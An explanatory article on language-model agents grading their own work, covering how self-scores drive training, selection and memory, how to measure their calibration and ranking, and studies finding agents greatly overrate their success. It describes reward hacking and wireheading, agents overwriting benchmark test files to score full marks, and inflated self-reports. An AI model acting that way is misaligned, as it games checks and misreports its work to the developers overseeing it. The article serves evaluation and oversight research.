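# When AI agents score their own work: self-evaluation as a training and selection signal

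## How an agent's score of its own work becomes a fitness signal

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or querying a website. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists an agent's usual parts as the model itself, which interprets goals and makes plans, and supporting modules for perception, planning, memory and tools. Because the model can read as well as write, a developer can show it its own finished work and ask how good it is. Developers now use the answers to train agents, choose among their drafts and decide what they remember. Whether that is wise depends on how closely the answers match what the agents achieved.

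In a hypothetical example, an agent receives a software bug report and a copy of the code, searches the files, edits a function, runs any tests it finds and stops. The transcript is the record of what it wrote, did and saw. The developer then asks the agent to rate its repair from 0 to 10, and it answers 9. That 9 is a self-score, a number or verdict that an agent, or another copy of the same model, gives to the agent's own work. The developer also runs a second set of tests, which the agent never saw. Their result is the outcome, or what an external check records about the work. For other agents, the outcome might be the final state of a database or a month of sales.

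An agent's score of its own work has little effect if it is only logged. It becomes a fitness signal when it determines which behaviour training reinforces or which candidates a selection process keeps. This arrangement is called coupling. Hidden tests can also serve as a fitness signal, and they may favour different repairs from those the self-score favours.

### Where the grade can act

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write one step of self-improvement as

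Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

where Π is the agent, τ its transcript, r the feedback and Π′ the changed agent. Their definition lets r come from the environment or from internal signals such as the agent's own confidence. For the bug-repair agent, r could be the test result or the 9.

The deepest change reaches the model's weights, the numbers that fix how probable each next token is. Policy-gradient training takes its name from the policy, the agent's rule for choosing what to write or do next. The developer samples several attempts, scores them, and shifts the weights so that well-scored attempts become more probable and badly scored ones less so. For a single attempt the shift is proportional to

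A × ∇ log π(o | q)

Here q is the task, o the attempt, and π(o | q) the probability that the model produces that attempt. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability fastest, and A, the advantage, sets the sign and size of the step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, puts several training methods into this form and treats the reward function as a separate, replaceable part. The rest of the formula stays the same whether the reward comes from test results or self-scores.

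The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes the advantage by comparing attempts at the same task. The model makes G attempts, each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, and

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

An attempt that scores above the group's average gets a positive advantage, and one that scores below it gets a negative advantage. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question and, in the basic version, gave every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a wrong step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. A variant scores each reasoning step. The full objective also limits the gain from changing a token's probability in one update, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The rewards came from a separate reward model whose training data was based on whether answers were correct,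 so they depended indirectly on outcomes.

Now put self-scores in. Suppose the bug-repair agent makes four attempts at one bug, and the hidden tests pass two of them:

| Repair | Self-score | Advantage from self-scores | Hidden tests | Advantage from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +1.00 | fail (0) | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | +0.33 | pass (1) | +1 |
| 3 | 8 | +0.33 | fail (0) | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.67 | pass (1) | +1 |

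Training on the self-scores pushes the model hardest towards a repair that fails and hardest away from one that works.

Uniform generosity is harmless in GRPO, though. Adding a point to all four grades raises the mean by the same point, so the advantages do not change. But dividing by the standard deviation stretches any nonzero spread to the same size, so grades of 8.9, 8.8, 8.8 and 8.5 yield exactly the advantages in the table. Noise of a few tenths of a point then affects the weights as much as a difference of several points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes the related bias towards questions whose rewards vary little, and adds that dropping the division also has a drawback, because rare correct answers to hard questions then count for less. If all four repairs get an 8, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal.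 *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, includes a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

A developer can also use self-scores to choose between outputs or versions of an agent without changing the model's weights. The developer might ship the repair with the highest self-score, or run two versions of the agent with different prompts and keep the one with the higher average. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model the scaffold, and describes changes to it as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. Inflating every score equally doesn't affect which draft is picked as the best, just as it doesn't affect GRPO. But if the developer accepts every repair scored 7 or higher, an agent that adds two points to every score will get broken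 repairs through.

The last place the score can act is memory. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest example, an agent design in which an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component reads the transcript and score and writes a short lesson. The lesson goes into a memory that the actor reads on its next attempt, and this repeats until the evaluator accepts the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a coding example in which, after three failures, the agent stores the lesson that it keeps forgetting empty input lists, and it checks for them on the next try. In Reflexion, the evaluator's score controls both what enters memory and when the agent stops, so if the evaluator wrongly accepts an attempt, the loop ends without a lesson from it.

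Only some of the evaluators in Reflexion are the model itself. For question answering, Shinn and colleagues compared answers with the correct ones, which is an outcome. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, they tried both a language model's verdict and a hand-written rule. The rule triggered reflection when the agent got the same response to the same action for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the agent wrote its own unit tests. They usually capped memory at one to three reflections. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same design. An evaluator scores the agent after each action, and a zero adds a reflection to a memory that keeps the latest three.

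### Four kinds of self-score

The most familiar kind of self-score is an explicit grade. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model wrote a justification of at most 100 words before giving each grade. Grades for the same answer vary, so the researchers averaged three.

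A developer can instead ask a fresh copy of the model to judge the repair. This still counts as a self-score, because the copy has the same weights and any blind spots in them. But it doesn't see the earlier conversation, including the reasoning that persuaded the agent its repair was right, and the developer can give it its own tools to inspect the result.

Agreement among a model's own answers can serve as a score without any written judgement. The model answers the same question many times, a script counts how often each answer appears, and a majority-vote reward goes to the answers that match the most frequent one. This is easy for a mathematics problem with a single number as its answer. It is awkward for bug repairs because two correct patches may have almost no lines in common, so one would have to run them on the same inputs and compare their behaviour. Ren and colleagues call agreement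 a proxy for correctness that fails when a model is confidently wrong, since more samples then repeat the same error.

Token-level confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns while writing. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the log-probability of a whole response as its reward:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

A three-token response with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a total probability of 0.36 and a reward of about −1.02, the natural log of that probability. Each additional token can only lower the reward, so the raw figure favours short responses. That paper calls its log-probability an "LLM-as-a-Judge" self-reward. Yuan and colleagues use the same label for written grades, although the two measures have little in common except that both come from the model itself.

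### Why builders want self-scores

Outcomes are often slow to arrive, expensive to measure or unavailable. People have to write hidden tests, and sales figures arrive months after the decision that caused them. Some work has no test at all. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of whether a web page's layout feels polished or generic. People can judge this, but collecting their judgments is expensive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between answers, usually requires tens of thousands of labels. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the cost of new preference data as the reason for having the model label its own answers.

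Evolutionary computation faced the same shortage decades earlier. Its algorithms breed many candidate designs and keep the fittest, which requires many fitness evaluations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) cites three-dimensional airflow simulations that took over ten hours each, and art and music, where people had to judge the candidates and got tired. Researchers therefore trained faster, approximate fitness functions to stand in for the real ones. Most used the approximation to score designs directly, while some used it to choose the starting designs and guide the breeding of new ones. Jin warned that a search guided by the approximation alone is very likely to settle on a "false optimum", a design that is best only according to the approximation, and recommended re-evaluating some candidates with the original function.

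In December 2022 Bai and colleagues used a model's judgements of model output to train a chat assistant. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a short written list (the "constitution"), revised it, and learned from the revisions. The trained assistant then produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the better of each pair according to a principle. These choices trained a preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. About ten principles replaced the human labels for harmlessness, though people still provided the labels for helpfulness.

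Reflexion followed in March 2023, as did *Self-Refine* (2023), in which one model drafts, comments on the draft and rewrites it, with no training at all. Both confined the effect of a self-score to the task at hand. In January 2024 Yuan and colleagues put it into the weights, and used one model as both writer and judge. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. To get the grading examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked and kept the evaluations that agreed with the human ranking. They also discarded some examples with the commonest score, because so many answers had received a 4. The resulting model, M1, entered this loop:

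1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the manner of the human-written ones.
2. M1 writes four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. M1 grades each answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the average becomes its score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair; if their scores tie, the pair drops out.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model, turns M1 into M2.

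M1 graded its own answers, which yielded 3,964 pairs for training M2. M2 did the same, yielding 6,942 pairs for training M3. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-4 preferred each model to its predecessor. The process relied more on outside judgment than the title *Self-Rewarding Language Models* implies. The grading examples had been filtered using human rankings, and Claude 2, another company's model, compared successive checkpoints on 253 validation examples to decide when each round should stop.

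By 2026, developers were using this kind of grading in agents that work for hours. Anthropic describes "Ralph Wiggum" loops, in which scripts keep an agent iterating continuously, and its own three-agent design. In that design, a planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator clicks through the running program and grades it. The generator and evaluator agree beforehand on what "done" will mean for each chunk of work. Each criterion has a hard threshold, and work that scores below any of them goes back to the generator. Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, quoted in InfoQ (2026), separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tended to overrate their own results.

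### When the grade and the tests disagree

Suppose the bug-repair agent gives 50 repairs a 95 per cent probability of success and another 50 a 65 per cent probability. All of the first 50 pass the hidden tests, and none of the rest do. The agent's overconfidence gap, its mean predicted success minus its actual success rate, is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. Its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates, is poor, because repairs rated at 65 per cent never work. Yet its discrimination, the ability of its scores to rank successes above failures whatever their average level, is perfect. The false acceptance rate is the share of failed or harmful attempts that the judge accepts as successes. If a developer accepts every repair rated above 60 per cent, that rate is 100 per cent. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent cuts it to zero without any change in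 the agent's answers.

Training can disturb any of these quantities. Grade inflation is a rise in self-scores without a matching rise in outcomes. For example, the agent's average prediction might climb from 80 to 90 per cent while the number of repairs that pass the tests stays at 50. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, as when an agent gets a higher grade by adding reassuring comments to a repair but leaves the bug in place. Wireheading is the form of reward hacking in which the agent controls the measurement itself. This is easier when the reward is the agent's own grade, because the agent can give itself a 10 without having to tamper with hidden tests.

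## How to measure whether self-scores track outcomes

To find out how far to trust an agent's self-scores, a developer compares them with outcomes over many attempts. The developer decides how to check outcomes before looking at any scores, then records the score and outcome of each attempt and computes a few measures from the pairs. Finally, the developer repeats the process on the attempts that the training or selection loop would keep.

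### Fixing the outcome check first

The check comes first because people tend to investigate results that surprise them. Suppose the bug-repair agent rates a repair 9 out of 10 and the hidden tests fail it. The developer investigates, finds that one test was too strict, and changes the result to a pass. Nobody rechecks the failed repair that the agent rated 3, although the same test may have been too strict for that one too. Such corrections make the outcomes match the self-scores more closely, so the agent looks more accurate than it is. Whoever rechecks doubtful results should not know the self-scores.

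Doubtful results are common, even in published benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building checkers for agent tasks, audited the official checks of six benchmarks. In the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 36 of 106 audited tasks still gave the reference solution full marks after one block of its changes was removed. In MCP-Atlas, which uses a language model as the judge, 72 of 500 tasks got different verdicts on identical input. Checks also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 23 failures recorded by WebArena, a set of website tasks, and found five wrong verdicts, but none among 24 failures from WorkArena. The audit behind *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 of 731 coding tasks for defects such as tests that required file names missing from the instructions. The cleaned version has 642 tasks.

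A developer can catch many of these faults with a handful of trial inputs. The check should accept the reference solution and a correct solution written differently. It should reject an attempt that changes nothing and a reference solution with one piece missing. It should also give the same result when run twice on the same attempt. The agent must have no access to the check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that agents in SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, could overwrite the test files and score 100 per cent without solving anything.

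Some outcome checks are themselves models. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) took its success labels from a judge model that compared the agent's answer with the reference answer. The judge also makes errors, and people can estimate its error rate by grading a sample by hand. If the judge and the agent are the same model, mistakes they share will count as accurate self-assessment.

### Asking for a score that matches the check

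The self-score and the check should concern the same event. If the outcome is "all hidden tests pass", the agent should estimate the probability that they will. A quality grade of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of success. Such grades can still rank attempts, but the developer can't use them to detect overconfidence without first working out what success rate goes with each grade.

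Calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps depend on the same flip of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 50 per cent for each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25 per cent for the whole task. But the task succeeds 50 per cent of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

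Raw log-probabilities tend to be higher for short responses, so if long attempts also fail more often, the score will seem to predict failure when it is only measuring length. Evaluators also need a rule for missing scores. Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recorded a missing or malformed confidence as 50 per cent, while *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) excluded tasks without a valid report from its calculations. Excluding them makes the agent look better than it is if it tends not to report a confidence on tasks it fails.

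### The measures, worked through on 100 repairs

Take 100 repairs from the hypothetical agent, of which 25 pass the hidden tests. The agent also gives each repair a verdict:

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 22 | 54 | 76 |
| Agent rejects | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Two measures need nothing more than these counts:

False acceptance rate = accepted failures / all failures = 54/75 = 72%

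Success rate among accepted attempts = accepted successes / all accepted = 22/76 ≈ 29%

The agent accepts 88 per cent of its working repairs, but also 72 per cent of the broken ones. A developer who shipped every repair would have a success rate of 25 per cent. Shipping only the repairs the agent accepts would raise that rate by about four percentage points, but discard three working repairs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this increase the verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*

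The success rate among accepted attempts depends on how often the agent succeeds overall. If 80 of the 100 repairs had worked and the agent had still accepted the same shares of good and bad ones, 83 per cent of the accepted repairs would have worked. That is only three points above the overall success rate, though it makes the agent look like a much better judge. Reports of this measure should therefore give the overall success rate next to it.

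The other measures use stated probabilities. Suppose the agent gave 90 per cent to every repair it accepted and 40 per cent to every repair it rejected. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of attempt i, yᵢ for its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and n for the number of attempts. Then

Overconfidence gap = mean(pᵢ) − mean(yᵢ) = 78% − 25% = 53 points

The gap is easy to interpret, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. An agent that gave 0 per cent to every success and 100 per cent to the same number of failures would have a gap of zero.

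Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. The developer sorts attempts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the success rate there:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in bin b, acc_b their success rate and conf_b their mean stated probability. The success rate is 29 per cent in the 90 per cent bin and 12.5 per cent in the 40 per cent bin. The weighted average of the differences between stated probability and success rate is 0.53, the same as the overconfidence gap because the agent is too optimistic in both bins. Lin and colleagues caution that ECE changes with the number and type of bins, sometimes enough to change which method ranks first.

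The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for these repairs is 0.484, where lower is better. If an attempt's true chance of success is q and the agent states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is lowest when p equals q, so an agent cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. The score splits into three parts: 0.301 for miscalibration, plus 0.188 for the unpredictability implied by a 25 per cent success rate, minus 0.005 for separating good repairs from bad. The last part, which is tiny, is the only one that reflects any knowledge of which repairs work.

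AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that knowledge directly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one success and one failure at random, and bet that the success has the higher score. AUROC is the share of bets won, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of a random success and s⁻ that of a random failure. A score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The 25 successes and 75 failures form 1,875 pairs. The working repair has the higher score in 462 of them, the lower score in 162, and the same score in 1,251, for an AUROC of 0.58.

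### Calibration without discrimination

Now suppose the developer corrects the agent's numbers, replacing each 90 per cent with 29 per cent and each 40 per cent with 12.5 per cent. The table compares the original and corrected scores with a constant guess of 25 per cent for every repair:

| Measure | Agent's scores | Corrected scores | Always 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 53 points | 0 | 0 |
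| ECE | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.484 | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The correction removes all the overconfidence but gives the developer no new information about which repairs work. The corrected agent is no better than the constant guess on gap and ECE, and only slightly better on Brier score. A large fall in ECE after training can therefore mean only that the agent has learned how often it fails. Hathidara attributes much of the fall in that paper's training experiments to this.

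Platt scaling makes the same kind of correction by fitting an S-shaped curve from scores to success rates. As long as the curve rises, the order of the attempts stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used this method to bring one coding model's ECE down to 0.01. The developer should fit the curve on some attempts and test it on others, since a correction will look good on the data used to fit it.

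Poor calibration is therefore easier to repair than poor ranking. A few hundred attempts with known outcomes can fix the scale of a score that ranks well, but no rescaling can separate successes from failures that received the same score. Real models can also rank about equally well but differ widely in calibration. On a sentence-completion test, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.18 for one model, and an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.02 for another.

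### Which measure matters depends on the use

Calibration hardly matters for group-relative training (GRPO), because inflating every score in a group equally doesn't change the advantages. Suppose four attempts have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and the agent scores them 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0. The mean score is 0.95 and the mean outcome is 0.5, so the agent is overconfident by 45 points. But the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, which makes the advantages −1, −1, 1, 1, the same as the outcomes would give. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying a group's rewards by any positive number, with or without adding a constant, leaves the advantages unchanged.

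The rescaling in that result depends on dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division. With Dr. GRPO, the four self-scores would produce advantages of ±0.05 where the outcomes produce ±0.5, so the step would be in the right direction but a tenth of the size.

Ranking attempts in the wrong order does harm under either method. If the agent scores the same four attempts 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, the gap is still 45 points, but GRPO reinforces one broken repair as strongly as one working repair and discourages the other working one. Near-ties can do even more damage. *ViRA* shows that when eleven of twelve attempts tie and the twelfth scores slightly lower, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in a group where half are right.

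For accept-or-reject verdicts, the useful measure is the acceptance rate for successes minus the acceptance rate for failures. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call this difference J in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic reward checks. For the 100 repairs, J is 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16. If errors depend only on whether an attempt succeeded, subtracting the group's average score cancels the overall leniency and leaves a training signal J times as strong as true outcomes would give. Dividing by the standard deviation as well multiplies the signal by a further factor. The formula no longer holds if particular wording or formatting triggers acceptance, because the agent can learn to produce it.

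When a developer uses self-scores to pick the best of several drafts, the success rate of the top-scored drafts is a better guide than AUROC, because the choice depends only on the top of the ranking and AUROC averages over all of it. Suppose five of ten drafts work, and the agent ranks one broken draft first, then the five working drafts, then the other four broken ones. The AUROC is fairly high, at 0.8, but the developer ships a broken draft because it has the top score.

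Using an acceptance threshold requires both ranking and calibration. Suppose shipping a working repair saves one hour and shipping a broken one loses three. Accepting a repair then saves time on average only if its chance of working exceeds 75 per cent. The agent gives 76 repairs a 90 per cent chance, so the developer would accept them all, saving 22 hours on the 22 that work and losing 162 hours on the 54 that don't. With the corrected figure of 29 per cent, the developer would accept none of them.

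Choosing between versions of an agent by average self-score can keep the worse one, even if each version's scores rank its own repairs perfectly well. If version A predicts 65 per cent success and achieves 35, while version B predicts 70 and achieves 30, this method keeps B. Average self-scores are a reliable way to compare versions only if both are overconfident by the same amount.

### When a score only measures difficulty

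A high AUROC over many tasks may show only that the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing one nine times and the other once. A predictor could give every attempt at the first bug a 90 per cent chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10 per cent chance. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts would be 0.90. Within either bug it would be 0.50, because all attempts at the same bug get the same score. An ordinary correlation coefficient computed over all the attempts has the same flaw.

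A high AUROC across pooled attempts can reflect task difficulty alone, even when the dataset contains many comparisons. In the repeated-attempt datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, over 99.93 per cent of the success–failure pairs came from different tasks or different models. A predictor that knew only how hard each task was for each model reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 overall, but did no better than chance within tasks. Such a score can help a developer decide which bugs to attempt or where to spend computing time. It is useless as a reward for GRPO, because every attempt in a group gets the same score.

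Evaluators can control for task difficulty by having the agent attempt each task several times and comparing successes only with failures at the same task. This excludes the many tasks that the agent always or never solves. In three of the datasets, only 22 to 28 per cent of model–task combinations had both outcomes. When an agent reports confidence at every step, Hathidara also compares attempts at the same step number, since the step count alone can predict success. Self-scores can still predict success after controlling for difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence after such a control.

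Difficulty also affects the gain from discarding rejected work and trying again. Lu and colleagues tested their predicted gain by having models retry up to ten times until a judge accepted an answer, and the prediction fitted better at ten attempts than at three. But suppose the 100 repairs were for 100 different bugs, of which the agent can always fix 25 and never fix the other 75. If the agent ships only the accepted repairs, 29 per cent of them work. If it instead retries every rejected bug until it accepts a repair, it ships 100 repairs and only 25 work, so the gain disappears.

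### How many attempts are enough

A sample of 100 repairs gives imprecise estimates. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 62 to 82 per cent for the false acceptance rate of 72 per cent, and about 19 to 39 per cent for the 29 per cent success rate among accepted repairs. The interval for J is roughly 0 to 0.32, so these data barely distinguish the agent from one that accepts repairs at random. Four times as many repairs would halve the width of each interval. Precision usually depends most on the number of cases with the rarer outcome. Kaddour and colleagues tested 100 tasks per model, but one model solved only 22, and a typical AUROC of 0.58 had an interval from 0.46 to 0.70.

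Bootstrapping is a common way to get such intervals. A program resamples the data with replacement, recomputes the measure, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results. It should sample whole tasks, with all their attempts and steps. The 30 confidence reports from a 30-step attempt share one outcome, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

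Small samples also inflate ECE. If an agent's self-score is 50 per cent and its true success rate is also 50 per cent, the observed success rate in a bin of ten attempts will still differ from the self-score by 12 points on average. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, these chance differences all appear as miscalibration. When there are few attempts, the Brier score or a smaller number of bins is safer.

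### Measuring again on what the loop selects

The first set of measurements describes ordinary attempts, but a loop that retries or searches produces a different mix of attempts. Suppose an agent has a false acceptance rate of 72 per cent and makes four attempts at a bug it cannot fix. If its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of those attempts 99 per cent of the time. Errors on the same bug probably aren't independent, so the developer has to run the loop and count how often it accepts a failed fix.

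The mix of errors a judge makes also changes as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from the strongest. They recommend measuring a judge's errors on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

For this second round, the developer should run the outcome check on separate random samples of the attempts the loop kept and the attempts it discarded. The kept attempts are enough to estimate the success rate among accepted work. The false acceptance rate also depends on how many failures the agent rejected, which the developer can estimate only from the discarded attempts.

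## What measurements of agents' self-assessment have found

Researchers have mostly measured the scores agents give their ordinary attempts, before those scores have been used for training or selection. When hidden tests check the work, agents usually turn out to have greatly overestimated their success rate. Their ability to rank good attempts above bad ones varies much more, from none to enough to be useful.

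Kaddour and colleagues compared self-scores made before, during and after the work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. Three models attempted the tasks, and the benchmark's tests determined which attempts succeeded. A fresh copy of the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, the copy received only the task and the existing code. During the work, it received the transcript up to the 25, 50 and 75 per cent marks. Afterwards, it received the finished patch, already applied to the code. The copies could read and search files but not run anything.

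| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

After doing the work, every model predicted at least twice the success rate it achieved. The Brier scores of these estimates were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Guessing each model's overall success rate for every task would have given better (lower) scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

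The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed attempts were 70 per cent or higher, while only 11 per cent of the estimates for successful ones were below 30 per cent. With the ordinary review of a finished patch, a developer who accepted every patch rated at 70 per cent or more would have accepted 72 per cent of the failed ones.

### Similar scores for very different work

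Small models that run on a laptop are more overconfident than large ones, mainly because they fail more often. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two nine-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success before taking any action. On TBLite, the easier of the two benchmarks, the overconfidence gap was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B.

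Adding those gaps to the success rates gives the models' predictions. GLM-5.2 predicted about 86 per cent success and solved 73 per cent of attempts. Tmax-9B predicted about 77 per cent and solved 55, and Qwen3.5-9B predicted about 80 per cent and solved 42. The predictions varied by only about nine points across models whose success rates varied by 31. All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

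The same pattern may explain why one recent model's self-assessments appear modest. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studied whether agents can manage their working time, but in preliminary experiments it also asked agents how well they had done. The tasks came from ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a working copy from scratch, without internet access. Hidden tests score the copy from 0 to 100 per cent.

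Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65 per cent of the tests on average and GPT-5.5 passed 60 per cent. Both overrated their results by an average of 20 points, often giving themselves about 80, and their self-scores correlated little with the test results. In a later round with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. For example, it gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

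Opus 5 may just be a better programmer with the same habit of guessing in the 80s. Its average result was 96.8 per cent, so almost any guess in that range would be too low. Its score for its copy of the programming language PHP suggests that it had not become cautious in general. Opus 5 and Sol both recognised that this task had gone badly and guessed about 70, but the real scores were 7 and 14.5 per cent. A developer who saw only the average gap might conclude that Opus 5 never overrates its work.

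The wording of the questions also limits what these results show. In the first round, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for a score based on the agent's "own sense of effort", and in the second they asked, "How well did you do?" They did not ask in either round what share of the hidden tests would pass. This mismatch could explain part of the average error, but hardly a score of 95 for a program that fails most of its tests. They also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but asked them only about time.

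### Watching the work does not reliably help

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made before the work ranked the attempts slightly better than estimates made afterwards, when the agent knew more about the task. This held for all three models, but the 95 per cent intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. No single difference is statistically significant, so the evidence that earlier estimates are better is weak, but there is also no sign that seeing the patch helped.

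Seeing the finished patch could mislead the reviewer, as it did in a task to expose a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, one copy of the agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. Another copy, shown the patch, noted that the logic seemed sound and estimated 82 per cent, but the patch failed. Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates, and for two of the models it may also have improved the ranking.

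During the work, the models became less confident, but two of the three did so about equally on successes and failures. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate fell from 67 per cent at the first checkpoint to 47 at the last. That cut its overconfidence gap from 32 points to 12, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 per cent to 17, ten points below its true success rate, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its confidence fell slightly further on the attempts that succeeded than on those that failed. Stopping either model's attempts when its confidence dropped would have ended good and bad attempts alike. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC, however, rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

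*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found, by contrast, that every Claude Sonnet model tested became more overconfident as it worked through a task, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The study ran ten models on 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its own chance of eventual success.

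Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent in the middle of its own work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues gave the transcript to a fresh copy and told it to look for signs of confusion. That instruction may have produced some of the doubt. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show why their results differed. Still, the results mean that a developer can't assume whether confidence will rise or fall as a task proceeds.

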